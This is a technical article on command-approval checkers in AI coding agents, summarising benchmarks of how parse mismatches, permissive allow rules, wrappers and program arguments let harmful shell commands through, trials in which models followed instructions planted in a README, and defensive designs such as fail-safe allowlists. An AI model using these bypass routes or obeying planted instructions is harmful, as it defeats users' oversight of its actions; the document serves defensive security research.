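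Li wrote three sets of rules, called profiles, and translated them as closely as possible into each product's format. The read-only profile allows 18 inspection programs such as `ls` and `grep`, six read-only `git` subcommands, and limited forms of `find` and `sed`. The development profile has a shorter allow list, which includes `npm test`, and deny rules for programs such as `rm`. The deny-list profile has a broad allow list and deny rules for ten programs.

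### Results on the attack strings

Six test sets contained 4,174 active strings in total. The last column shows the lowest and highest shares that any of the eight checkers approved under the read-only profile.

| Test set | Active strings | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from past security advisories | 33 | 6% to 64% |
| Combinations of shell grammar | 405 | 1.5% to 56% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 0.9% to 46% |
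| Altered versions of other commands | 2,685 | 3.6% to 49% |
| Inspection programs with unusual arguments | 55 | 16% to 85% |
| Changes to the project's own files | 28 | 14% to 96% |

On the three largest sets, five checkers approved between 0.9% and 10.3% of the strings. The other three, which approved between 28% and 56%, were the two that don't build a syntax tree and the one that lets an allow rule override a correct "ask".

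Six of the eight checkers approved more of the attack templates under the deny-list profile than under the read-only one. The share rose from 4% to 22% in one checker and from 43% to 87% in another. Part of the increase is by design, because Li used the same strings for both profiles and a broad allow list permits some commands that the read-only policy prohibits. Still, a broad allow list with only a few deny rules is likely to let many harmful commands through.

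### Where the readings diverged

Li traced the wrong approvals to 17 root causes, after merging variants that came from the same fault.

| Type of root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker and Bash parse the string differently | 7 |
| A permitted program's arguments, variables or redirections do something the policy prohibits | 5 |
| The sandbox is switched off, or a classifier treats a harmful command as safe | 2 |
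| An allow rule overrides a correct "ask" | 1 |
| The agent's default settings are permissive when nobody is there to answer prompts | 2 |

Li's analysis centres on three places where what the checker approves can differ from what Bash executes. One is the parse, where the checker misses a command or misreads its words. Another is the program itself. In this case the checker and Bash identify the same commands, but a program that people use for reading can also write files or start other programs. The checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 cases built to test this, and none of these cases required a parsing error.

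The last is *confinement*, the limits under which the command runs. When Li tested one agent's read-only sandbox by itself, it prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of those cases. But the agent ran a command outside the sandbox if it matched an allow rule, and 39 of the 55 did.

The count of 17 root causes doesn't show how often each one leads to a wrong approval, because a single parsing fault could affect thousands of strings or only a few. The test set rates don't separate the causes either, because a string with strange syntax may also contain a redirection that the checker ignores.

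### From test strings to working agents

A checker is only one part of an agent, so Li also ran the complete agents with two models, gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4.1-flash. Seven of the agents had rules that should have stopped the commands. Prohibited effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with gpt-5.6-luna and in 24 of 33 with deepseek-v4.1-flash. In six of the other nine deepseek-v4.1-flash trials, the model never issued a shell command, so the checker had no command to stop.

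Li asked the models directly for these commands, so the trials show that the faults work in complete products, but not how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller test on two agents, Li instead put the instructions in a project's README file. The OpenAI model produced the prohibited effect in all nine trials and the DeepSeek model in three of nine.

The results are milder for ordinary work. Li replayed 60 recorded sessions of agents working on real software repositories, with a total of 1,457 shell calls, and compared the decisions of six of the checkers with what the commands did. Three of the checkers each approved about 350 calls, nine of which broke the read-only policy. Five of those nine only refreshed an index file that `git` keeps for its own use. The other four edited a file with a permitted program, which an explicit deny rule would have prevented.

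For these three checkers, about one approved call in 40 broke the policy, or one in 90 without the index files. None of the nine calls contained a command that the parser had missed. This supports the idea that parse mismatches are mainly a problem in deliberate attacks, while accidents more often come from commands that the checker parsed correctly. The other three checkers ranged from 5 violations in 185 approved calls to 636 in 1,198, so the choice of product and settings also affects how often accidents happen.

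### Public security advisories

Li counted 171 public advisories, published between July 2025 and October 2026, about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents. The other 113, about two thirds, concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to messaging services and the user's computer.

This doesn't show that OpenClaw's checker was twenty times worse than the average of the others, because OpenClaw became popular quickly in early 2026 and attracted many security researchers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found 470 advisories of all kinds between 31 January and 15 April, beginning with a coordinated audit that produced 73. Only 77 of the 470 concerned the part that approves commands. The total had reached 602 by 15 May, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable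 Runtimes* (2026).

Many of the advisories also share a cause. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the problems in OpenClaw's approval engine to the assumption that software can identify a command from its text alone. Researchers found many ways to break that assumption, and each could become a separate advisory. The number of advisories is good evidence that the problem recurs in real products, but readers can't use it to rank those products. An advisory also doesn't mean that anyone exploited the flaw.

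### The price in needless prompts

Li measured caution by giving the checkers 161 harmless read-only commands under the read-only profile. Another 316 commands weren't read-only, so a checker should have asked about or refused them. The last column of the table uses each prompt rate to estimate how many prompts would appear in a day if an agent ran 200 harmless commands like the 161.

| Checker | Read-only commands not allowed (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) | Needless prompts per 200 |
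|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 37 (23%) | 2 | 46 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 (17%) | 2 | 35 |
| Continue | 18 (11%) | 18 | 22 |
| Four most lenient | 3 to 6 (2% to 4%) | 12 to 53 | 4 to 7 |

The eighth checker isn't in the table because Li tested it with its standard check instead of the common policy. It held up none of the read-only commands and allowed 219 of the others.

Over an eight-hour day, a user of one of the lenient checkers would therefore see a needless prompt every hour or two, compared with about six an hour in Codex. But Codex and Mistral Vibe wrongly allowed far fewer commands. Codex may prompt less often in practice, because a command that matches no rule can still run inside its sandbox.

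The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for Codex's rate runs from 17% to 30%, and only nine commands separate Codex from Mistral Vibe. Li also left out 23 commands that couldn't run properly on their own, mostly script fragments with unset variables. Including them raises the rates to 31% for Codex and 26% for Mistral Vibe. In the replayed sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Codex's checker held up 27% of the read-only steps. This is close to the 23% in the constructed set, which suggests that the set was reasonably typical.

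Stricter checkers aren't always safer. Continue held up 18 of the 161 read-only commands and allowed 18 of the 316 others, while one of the lenient checkers held up 4 and allowed only 12. But that lenient checker approved 46% of the attack templates, so a checker can do well on everyday commands and still have a serious weakness. The trade-off isn't fixed either, since ShellPlan, a replacement checker that Li designed, held up 12 read-only commands and allowed none of the others.

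Making a checker stricter can cause it to block many more safe commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research checker that gives each command a risk score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. At the default threshold, the version without a language model blocked 76% of dangerous commands and 1.8% of safe ones. A stricter threshold raised these figures to 97% and 23%.

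Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, the share Liu and colleagues use as an illustration. Among 10,000 commands, the stricter setting would block 21 more dangerous ones and about 2,100 more safe ones, or about 100 additional safe commands for each additional dangerous one. If only 0.1% were dangerous, the ratio would be about 1,000 to one. Real attacks are probably even rarer for most users, so nearly all the prompts from a checker that relies on a stricter threshold alone will be for harmless commands.

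### How far the results apply

Li wrote or generated many of the attack strings to expose faults, so the violation rates aren't estimates of how often violations occur in normal use. The rates also depend on the reference policy. The read-only policy prohibits any lasting change to a file, and 20 of the 28 cases about the project's own files involved ordinary files that many users would let an agent edit. Li also had some incentive to choose difficult tests, because the same paper proposes ShellPlan as the solution.

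All the tests used Bash on Linux, so they don't cover zsh or PowerShell, where a checker written for Bash might do worse. Li also excluded closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. The problem extends beyond the eight agents tested. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists approving only exact readings of a shell command as a requirement for any agent that asks before running unlisted commands, and reports that Joshi's own product doesn't meet it.

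In a separate benchmark, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, on coding tasks containing planted misleading material. All six ran the same model. A command allow list reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 50.0%, while the share of legitimate task requirements the agents met fell by only 1.5 percentage points. With the list on, the attack success rate ranged from 18% in one agent to 95% in another.

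Automatically approving everything raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. In the comparison runs, a second model answered the permission requests, so the increase doesn't show how many attacks a person would have stopped. Zhu and colleagues also don't separate parse mismatches from other causes, so an attack that succeeded despite the allow list may have used a permitted program that the checker read correctly.

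Even a perfect score on a fixed test set would be weak evidence of safety. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that made the right decision in all 61 cases of a fixed table. Jing then introduced 50 small faults into the gate's code, one at a time, to see whether a larger collection of tests would detect them. The tests missed four, three of them because no test covered the changed behaviour. Developers who adjust a checker until it passes Li's sets could likewise leave faults that the sets don't cover.

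The rates apply to versions from November 2026 and will change as developers fix the faults. Li reported the new faults privately on 22 November, allowing 90 days for repairs, and withheld the inputs that trigger the unpatched ones. This protects users but means other researchers can't yet repeat every result. The maintainers of two of the eight agents had already archived their projects, so the faults in those agents may never be fixed.

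## Why is a correct parse not enough to know what a command does?

A parser can identify the commands in a string, but what those commands do depends on the programs, their arguments and the state of the machine. A checker only has to recognise two words to match `npm test`, but a user who allows that command has accepted whatever the tests do. GitHub requires developers to apply their permission checks even to strings its parser classifies as simple, because simplicity is "a syntactic property only".

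Adapting notation from Li, let Eff(*c*, σ) be everything that happens when the command *c* runs in state σ, where σ includes the files, variables, current directory and installed version of each program. An allow rule that covers a set of commands *A* is safe only if Eff(*c*, σ) is acceptable for every *c* in *A* and every state the agent might meet. A perfect parser lets the checker determine whether *c* is in *A*, but provides no information about Eff.

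### Options that change what a program does

Many tools for reading text, such as programs that search, sort or compare it, also have options that save the output to a file or start a helper program. Some treat a second file name as the place to write. A rule that permits such a program by name also permits these actions.

Claude Code makes an exception for `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them or run a command on each one. According to Anthropic, no prefix rule can approve a `find` command that deletes files, writes files or runs other commands. The user can save an exact rule for one such command, but not if the command contains a `*`, because Claude Code would treat the saved text as a pattern.

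Even a command that only reads can do harm. Adding one letter to `ps aux`, a common way to list running programs, makes it print their environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. On Windows, opening a file on a network path can send the user's credentials to the computer named in the path. Claude Code prompts the user for approval in both cases, but only because its developers studied these programs and paths.

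### Wrappers and interpreters

A wrapper's effect depends on the command inside it, and Claude Code looks inside only a fixed list of wrappers. The list excludes environment runners such as `devbox run`, which starts a command with a project's own set of tools. A rule for `devbox run *` therefore covers any command passed to `devbox run`, including one that deletes the project.

Some programs have options that make them act on a different machine. Claude Code normally treats commands that only display information about Docker containers as read-only, but it prompts for approval if an option selects a different Docker service, which may be on another machine.

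A shell parser can correctly report that `python` received one long argument, but it can't read the Python program that argument may contain. ShellPlan, Li's replacement checker, looks inside `timeout` and two other wrappers, but doesn't try to read programs passed to interpreters. It always asks for approval of interpreters and of programs such as `xargs` that build commands from their input.

### Commands whose behaviour is in project files

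`npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under "test". Suppose a user permanently approves `npm test` when it runs 40 harmless tests. A week later, the agent adds a step that empties the database before each run, and the project's settings happen to name a database that colleagues share. When the agent proposes `npm test` again, the rule matches because the command's text hasn't changed, and the command deletes the shared data.

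A correct parse doesn't show what most test and build tools will do, because they run the project's code. Li's formal guarantee for ShellPlan excludes `npm`, `make` and the Python test runner `pytest` for this reason. When Li allowed `pytest` under an otherwise read-only policy, 44 of the 398 approved commands violated the policy, not counting updates to git's index file. All 44 were `pytest` runs.

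A checker could read the script instead of the command that starts it. Jing tried this with 65 short shell scripts, 25 of which had prohibited effects when run unchecked. When the checker read each script's text, none of the 25 had those effects, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. But the harmless scripts ran only because Jing let scripts run when the checker returned "ask", which it did for comments and other boilerplate in all eight. Stopping on "ask" no longer blocked all eight once Jing removed the boilerplate before the check. A JavaScript test suite that loads hundreds of files would be much harder to judge this way.

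Another option is to tie the approval to the script's contents. *Sudo*, a Unix program that lets chosen users run commands with administrator rights, can do this. The manual for its rules file, sudoers, as published by Arch Linux, gives the example of a backup script in a directory that its operator can edit. The rule includes a *digest*, a fingerprint computed from the script's contents, and sudo refuses to run the script if the digest no longer matches. This would suit a deployment script that rarely changes, but it would work badly for tests because a coding agent constantly edits the tested files and each edit would trigger a prompt.

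Git's behaviour also depends on the repository, whose configuration can name programs for git to run. In one agent that Li tested, the software used git to check an untrusted repository's status before the model had proposed anything, and this started a program named in the repository's configuration. No check on the model's commands could have prevented this. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to open unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode and review any tasks and hooks, which can run code, before trusting the project.

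### Directories and program names

Most commands refer to files relative to the current directory, so an earlier `cd` changes what a later command acts on. Consider this string:

```
cd drafts; rm notes.txt
```

If the folder `drafts` exists, `cd drafts; rm notes.txt` deletes the `notes.txt` inside it. If the folder doesn't exist, `cd` fails, the shell carries on because of the semicolon, and `rm` deletes the `notes.txt` in the original directory. A parser returns the same two commands in both cases.

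To judge such strings, a checker must track the directory from one command to the next. Jing's checker can't do this between commands that run in sequence. ShellPlan asks about every `cd`, which is safe but inconvenient. In 12 of the agent sessions Li replayed, all 345 commands began by changing to the project's directory, and ShellPlan approved none of them.

Command names are unreliable because a user or agent can start the same program by its bare name or full path, through another shell, or from a renamed copy. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The sudoers manual describes rules that allow every command except a few as "advisory at best", because users can copy a forbidden program and run it under a new name.

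Checkers can handle some of these variations. PowerShell has several short names for its built-in commands, and Claude Code converts the common ones to the full name before applying a rule. Jing's checker computes a digest of any program a command names by its path, so it can recognise a renamed copy. But somebody has to maintain a list of known digests, and every software update changes them.

Conversely, a familiar name can start an unfamiliar program. For example, a project could contain its own program called `ls`. ShellPlan refuses to run any program stored inside the project, which prevents this as long as the programs elsewhere on the machine are trustworthy.

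### A rule for one website

`curl` is a program that downloads from web addresses. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants to allow downloads from GitHub only and writes this rule:

```
Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)
```

Anthropic calls rules like this fragile and lists four kinds of command that the rule fails to match:

| Variation | Why the rule doesn't match |
|---|---|
| An option comes before the address | The text after `curl` is no longer the address |
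| The address begins with `https` | The rule says `http` |
| A short link leads to GitHub | The command contains only the short link |
| The address is in a variable | The command contains only the variable's name |

All four result in prompts, so they are inconvenient rather than dangerous. The rule is even narrower than it appears from the list, because the space before the final `*` means it covers GitHub's home page but not a file below it.

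The rule is also too broad because the `*` allows any other arguments after the address. These could save the download over an existing file or name a different website. With the option to follow redirects, `curl` would also go to another site if GitHub's server redirected it there.

A looser rule causes fewer prompts but creates worse problems. `Bash(curl *github.com*)` would match all the ordinary GitHub downloads, but also any `curl` command that contains `github.com` anywhere, such as in the output filename. The four variations would be dangerous in a deny rule, because each could let a forbidden download go unnoticed.

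All of this happens because the rule compares characters, while `curl` interprets its arguments. Whether an option comes before or after an address usually makes no difference to `curl`, but it affects whether a text pattern matches. A second address changes what `curl` does, but the pattern treats it as more text. OpenAI's word-by-word rules for Codex have the same weakness when an option comes in an unexpected place.

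Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and having the agent use Claude Code's own web tool instead. That tool has a separate field for the address, so Claude Code can extract the site's name and compare it with a rule for `github.com`. The user also needs a sandbox that limits network access, because a deny rule for `curl` doesn't stop every way of starting `curl`.

Even a reliable restriction to GitHub would not limit what the agent does there. Anyone can publish files on GitHub, and a command run with the user's credentials can change a project as well as read it. Microsoft advises users to check the destination and the action before they approve anything that affects an outside service.

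### The same problem in sudo

Administrators faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In a sudo mailing list post, "escaping *, in sudoers", Spangler (2004) explained that permitting a particular command is easy, but permitting everything except one option is "almost impossible" because users can put options in different orders.

Sudo is a useful comparison because it has no parsing problem. The shell has already interpreted the string by the time sudo starts, so sudo receives a finished argument list. But to apply a rule with wildcards, it joins the arguments back into one string, which loses the boundaries between them. The sudoers manual shows the result with a rule that lets operators display a system log:

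```
%operator ALL = /bin/cat /var/log/messages*
```

The `*` is there to cover older logs, such as `messages.1`. It also matches a space followed by the name of any other file, so operators can display the file that holds the system's encrypted passwords. The manual recommends a regular expression instead:

```
^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$
```

Sudo (2022) presented regular expressions as a new feature in version 1.9.10 and warned that simple wildcards can easily grant more than the administrator intended. A regular expression can require the arguments to begin with the log's name and contain no spaces, so that it matches only one file name. The announcement still expressed a dislike of regular expressions, because people often can't understand their own a day later.

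For anything complicated, the manual recommends checking the arguments in a separate script. Spangler likewise suggested giving users a checking script instead of access to `rm` itself. A developer could do the same for an agent, provided the agent can't edit the script.

### Positive specifications

A *positive specification* describes the commands that a checker may approve for one program. It lists the permitted options, states which of them take a value, and limits the number of *operands*, which are the arguments that are neither options nor their values. The checker asks about everything else. A simple specification for `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, might look like this:

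| Part of the command | What the specification permits |
|---|---|
| Options with a value | `-n` and `-c`, each followed by a whole number |
| Options without a value | `-q` and `-v` |
| Operands | Any number of files to read |

For `head -n 20 notes.txt`, the checker finds `-n`, takes `20` as its value and treats `notes.txt` as a file to read. If a future version of `head` gained an option that wrote to a file, the checker would prompt the user for approval because that option isn't on its list of allowed options. A list of forbidden options would miss it until somebody added it. Limiting the number of operands also guards against programs that would write to a second file name.

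The specification has to match how the program reads its arguments. If it wrongly says that an option takes a value, the checker will mistake the next word for that value and never check it. Li compared 1,213 options in ShellPlan's specifications with the installed programs, and found nine mismatches of this kind in the first round and none in the final one.

ShellPlan has specifications for 20 programs. It checks arguments before and after expansion because a variable can expand into an option. For `sed`, whose arguments contain small editing programs, it relies on a built-in `sed` mode that disables running commands and reading or writing other files.

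The specifications made a large difference in Li's tests of inspection programs with unusual arguments. An early version of ShellPlan without them approved 32 of the 55 harmful commands, and the final version approved none. A commercial agent with handwritten checks for 15 programs approved 20 of the harmful commands. Li also proved a limit on what approved commands can write, but the proof assumes that each program behaves as specified.

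### What specifications cost

*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes writing specifications for shell commands as "manual, laborious, and error-prone". Two experts spent over 200 hours studying the documentation of 120 commands just to work out what types of argument they take. Programs also differ between Linux, macOS and other systems, and between versions on the same system.

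Options can also interact. Ten options that can be combined freely allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a specification that lists options one by one relies on none of them becoming harmful alongside another. But Lamprou and colleagues found that 99.998% of commands in a large collection of GitHub scripts had no more than four options.

Gaps in a specification cause needless prompts. In the sessions that Li replayed, ShellPlan prompted for approval of 221 read-only steps. It prompted for 130 of them because it didn't support `cd`, and for another 68 because it had no specification for `nl`, a harmless program that numbers the lines of a file.

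Caruca automates much of the work. A language model extracts a program's options and arguments from its manual, and Caruca runs the program with many combinations of these in an isolated environment and records what it does. For `rm` alone, this produced about 8.7 million test cases. The resulting specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands, and the language model described 99.7% of options and arguments correctly.

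These results are promising, but Lamprou and colleagues designed Caruca mainly to help other tools speed up scripts and find bugs in them. An approval system needs a guarantee that a program will never write a file under the permitted options, and a finite number of runs can't provide one. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change what a program does. An attacker needs only one wrong entry, so a person would still have to review the specifications before a checker relied on them.

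## Which design choices stop a misread command from being approved?

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists *fail-safe defaults* among its principles for designing secure systems. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out somebody who should have had access, and that person complains. If a system instead permits access unless it finds a reason to refuse, a mistake usually lets in somebody who should have been refused, and nobody may notice.

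A command checker follows this principle if a prompt is its default. Approving a string *s* is safe if *P*(*s*), the commands that the checker extracts, includes all of *C*(*s*), the commands the shell might run, and the allow rules *A* cover all of *P*(*s*). The checker can't verify the first part for an arbitrary string, but its developers can establish it in advance for a limited set of strings. If *R* is that set, a checker with a fail-safe default uses this test and prompts the user about everything else:

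approve(*s*) if and only if *s* ∈ *R*, *P*(*s*) ≠ ∅ and *P*(*s*) ⊆ *A*

The middle test is there because a string without commands can still empty a file through a redirection.

Some products instead allow actions by default. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode allows everything inside the project folder with a few exceptions, such as reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords. A second version of its permission engine, developed in parallel, denies by default. According to OpenAI, a rule in Codex's rule language that doesn't state a decision counts as "allow", so a user who forgets that field in a rule meant to restrict a command permits the command instead.

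### Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

A checker that uses a denylist approves a string if the parser finds no listed command in it. It can therefore approve a harmful command that the parser missed or that the list's author didn't think of. With an allowlist, a command that the author didn't think of only causes a prompt.

People who write denylists often overlook commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block the operations they were meant to block.

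Codex contains both kinds of check, and Li ran them on the same 968 attack templates. With read-only allow rules, Codex's checker approved 2.1% of the templates. Codex also has a built-in classifier that looks for dangerous commands among those that no rule covers, and it labelled 98.6% of the templates safe. The classifier alone would have given almost no protection, but commands that no rule covers normally run in Codex's sandbox, which prevented every change outside the project when Li tested it on these templates.

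A deny rule is still useful alongside a narrow allowlist. It can only turn an approval or a prompt into a refusal, so it can't cause an unauthorised approval. It also works reasonably well against accidents, because a model that isn't trying to avoid the rule usually writes a command in its ordinary form. Using a deny rule to make up for a broad allow rule is risky. A user who allows every `git` command and denies `git push` depends on the checker recognising every way to write a push, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rules don't recognise them all. If the user instead allows only `git commit` and `git status`, any push triggers a prompt, however the agent writes it.

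### Permitted syntax

Developers can define *R* with a small grammar that lists the syntax the checker accepts. Here is one, in which braces mean "any number of these":

```
string    = command { separator command }
command   = word { word }
separator = "&&" | "||" | ";" | "|"
word      = one or more unaccented letters, digits, "-", "_", "." or "/"
```

This grammar allows `npm test && git status`. It excludes `ls *.txt` because an asterisk isn't a permitted character, and `npm test &&` because a command has to follow each separator. The grammar has no quotation marks, variables or wildcards, so each program receives its words as they appear in the string. The grammar also has to exclude any command whose first word is a reserved word such as `if` or `time`, because the shell treats these words as syntax.

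Codex uses a syntax allowlist of this type, accepting only plain words and four operators. The alternative is to accept all syntax except a list of dangerous constructions. Joshi notes that this approach causes fewer prompts but permits new syntax by default. The checker for the invented shell had this weakness. A list of permitted characters would have made it stop at `%` and prompt the user.

Li's results suggest that limiting syntax helps, although the products also differ in other ways. Codex approved 3.0% of the active strings made from combinations of shell grammar, while Roo Code, which uses a tokeniser, approved 56%. Codex and OpenCode both use tree-sitter, but with a broad allow list and a few deny rules, Codex approved 7% of the attack templates and OpenCode approved 36%. Mistral Vibe did about as well as Codex by adding checks on file paths and 15 particular programs. But Codex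 and Mistral Vibe also held up more harmless commands than the other products did.

Developers can reduce the number of prompts by accepting common constructions one at a time. Joshi gives redirections as an example. A checker that prompts for every redirection will annoy users and teach them to click yes. Accepting only redirections that discard output or combine two output channels removes many prompts, but the checker has to read each accepted form exactly. Every addition enlarges *R*, so developers must show again that the checker finds every command in the new strings.

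### Parse failures, long commands and empty results

A checker can apply this test only if its parser can report that it can't parse a string. Claude Code's parser can, and Claude Code then asks for approval. It also asks when a command is longer than 10,000 characters, which Anthropic set as the most the analysis can handle. Without a limit, a checker might approve a long string after parsing only the beginning, and the shell would run all of it. A checker should also ask for approval when its parser crashes or times out, because the parser hasn't successfully parsed the string in those cases either.

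GitHub's parser can't report failure, so the permission handler has to supply the safe default. GitHub requires it to deny a string that the parser can't identify, and describes three ways developers might get this wrong:

| Misuse | What the developer has tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running a string because the parser found a command name | *P*(*s*) ≠ ∅ | Whether a rule allows the command |
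| Running a string because the parser found nothing | *P*(*s*) = ∅ | Whether the parser understood the string |
| Skipping the rules because there is only one command | *P*(*s*) has one member | Whether a rule allows that member |

In each case, the developer has replaced *P*(*s*) ⊆ *A* with a test that says nothing about permission.

GitHub's handler refuses unclear strings, while Claude Code asks the user about them. Refusing is safer if nobody is watching or the user is unlikely to understand the string, but asking is more convenient when someone present can judge it.

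A rule that allows only an exact string the user has already approved works even when the parser fails, because the checker can compare the new string with the approved one character by character. The shell will find the same commands as before if the shell and its settings haven't changed. GitHub's handler permits such matches when the parser returns no names. The effects can still differ, because a wildcard may match different files the second time.

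### Combining several decisions

When deciding whether to approve a command, an agent may consult the user's rules, a syntax check, an administrator's policy and a user-written script. A fail-safe design keeps the strictest answer, so no component can turn another's "deny" or "ask" into "allow". Joshi states this as an *invariant*, a property that must hold in every case, and recommends testing every combination of rule, mode and script answer to check that the strictest answer is kept.

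Even an agent with a good parser can approve attacks if it lets an allow rule override a correct "ask". In Li's tests, the agent that did this approved 43% of the attack templates, while the other four agents that use tree-sitter approved between 0.9% and 9.3%.

Developers can't simply forbid every override of "ask", because an allow rule exists to remove prompts. They can solve this by giving each check a fourth possible answer, "no opinion". A rule list that doesn't mention a command returns "no opinion" instead of "ask". The strictest opinion decides, and the checker also prompts if no check has an opinion:

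| User's rules | Syntax check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No opinion | Run |
| No opinion | No opinion | Prompt |
| Allow | Ask | Prompt |
| Deny | Ask | Refuse |

The third row is the case that the faulty agent got wrong.

### Reading strictly to allow and broadly to deny

A parser must give the exact list of commands in a string for an allow rule to approve it safely, but a deny rule needs only a list that includes everything the shell might run, even if it also contains commands the shell won't run. Joshi concludes that a single reading can't serve both purposes, and recommends a strict reading for approving and a permissive one for refusing.

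The checker first uses a broad reading, which collects every word in the string that is in a possible command position. It refuses the string if any of those words is a denied command, and otherwise applies the approval test with its strict reading. Suppose a user denies `rm` and the agent sends a string with `rm` inside a loop. A strict parser stops at the loop and finds no commands, so the deny rule has nothing to match, but the broad reading still finds `rm`.

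Codex uses its strict reading for both purposes, so its deny rules miss commands in scripts that it won't split. Claude Code has several differences between its allow rules and its other rules, which Anthropic documents separately:

| Feature | Allow rules | Deny and ask rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compound commands | Every part needs a rule or read-only status | One matching part is enough |
| Variable assignment before a command | Skipped only for variables known to be safe | Always skipped |
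| Wildcard in a tool's name | Only after the name of a particular tool server | Anywhere |
| Matching a single setting of a tool call | Not possible | Possible for most settings |

Anthropic explains the last difference by noting that one unacceptable setting is enough to reject a call, while an acceptable one doesn't show that the whole call is safe.

The broad reading can also block harmless commands, such as a commit whose message contains `rm`. A developer can reduce this problem by refusing a command only when the strict reading confirms the match, and prompting the user when only the broad reading finds one. The user then gets an unnecessary question instead of an unexplained refusal. This weakens the deny rule slightly, because a careless user might approve a string that does contain the forbidden command.

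### CARE's alternative: rewrite the command and judge the result

A syntax allowlist gives up on difficult strings. CARE, the research checker by Liu and colleagues, tries to simplify them first. It removes outer shells, resolves unusual quoting, decodes some encoded text and undoes common ways of disguising a command. For example, it turns `sh -c "ls -l"` into `ls -l`. It then parses the simplified command and gives it a score with four parts:

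score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE's score for a command has four parts, each between 0 and 1. The first depends on the type of program, the second on the files the command names, the third on a bank of 139 known risky patterns, and the last on constructions such as nested commands. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and denies those that score 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it denies the command if there is strong evidence of danger and otherwise refers it to a language model.

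CARE needs no rules from the user. It scores a command on what it does as well as how the agent wrote it, so reading a system file scores lower than writing to it. It also interferes little with ordinary work. In a test, a model given up to five turns per task completed 65.3% of the tasks both with CARE and without any guard. CARE caught 91% of 250 dangerous commands disguised in various ways.

But CARE's default isn't fail-safe. Liu and colleagues give an unknown program a value of 0.35, which adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the score. That is below the 0.15 threshold, so CARE allows a program it doesn't recognise if nothing else in the command looks risky. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would stop such programs, but also plain downloads, which score 0.12. This probably explains much of the jump in both detections and false alarms that Liu and colleagues found at 0.10. At that threshold, CARE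 behaves more like an allowlist, including in how many false alarms it raises.

When CARE cannot parse a command, it denies it only if the command contains a word from a list of high-risk terms. Otherwise it calculates a score from whatever evidence it has. When Liu and colleagues gave it 65 dangerous bash commands, 11% failed to parse. They write that CARE denied these, but their reported detection rate of 89% is what one would expect if the unparsed commands had counted as misses.

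The language model reduced false alarms but made CARE weaker against some attacks. Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 commands for harmful tasks, then used an isolated environment to run the ones that CARE allowed. Without a guard, 75% ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37%, but adding the language model raised it to 53%. The same model wrote and judged the commands, which may have made it more likely to allow them.

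A syntax allowlist is the better basis for approving commands without a prompt, because its developers can state which strings it reads correctly and test that claim. A risk score has no such boundary, and an attacker who knows how CARE calculates its score can look for a harmful command that scores low. CARE suits agents that would otherwise have no check at all, or users who won't write rules. It can also add protection to a strict checker if its score can only cause a prompt or a refusal. An error in rewriting a command could then cause an unnecessary prompt or refusal, but not an approval.

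### How developers can test rules and parsers

The simplest tests check whether a rule covers what its author intended. In Codex, the author can attach examples to the rule itself:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["npm", "test"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["npm test", "npm test -- --verbose"],
    not_match = ["npm publish", "npm run deploy"],
)
```

The most useful examples under `not_match` are commands that the rule comes close to matching, since a rule for `npm test` is unlikely to match `ls` by accident. Claude Code catches another kind of mistake by warning at startup about most deny rules that name a tool it doesn't know. Otherwise, a misspelt deny rule would block nothing without anyone noticing.

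*Conformance vectors* are tests for the parser that pair an input with the output the specification requires. GitHub tells developers to generate them from the splitter's four states, so that the tests cover every transition between states, such as entering a quoted string inside a compound command. Developers must check the vectors again whenever the specification or the parser changes. If GitHub has versions of the parser in several programming languages, they should all produce the same output, but that doesn't show that bash would parse the input the same way.

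*Property-based tests* generate many inputs and check a relationship that should always hold. For example, GitHub tests that extra spaces between operators don't change the names the parser finds, and that an operator no longer splits the string once it is moved inside quotation marks. GitHub also requires the parser to ignore a variable assignment before a command, which is right for finding names but would be wrong for deciding permissions.

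Tests of an approval system should check properties of its decisions. For example, adding a forbidden command to an approved string must never leave it approved. Joshi suggests a broader test, the *near-miss table*, which takes every approved form, inserts each control character and unusual space at each word boundary, and adds each shell's peculiarities. None of the changed strings may move from "ask" to "allow". `git status` has three such boundaries, so 60 characters would give 180 strings for this command alone. Joshi recommends making a new table whenever developers loosen the checker.

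Only a comparison with a real shell, like Li's, tests whether the checker's list includes every program the shell starts (*C*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*s*)). Any program missing from the list counts as a fault in this test, even if the current rules would have allowed it. Developers need to repeat the test for every shell and version they support, but they only need to test strings that the checker approves.

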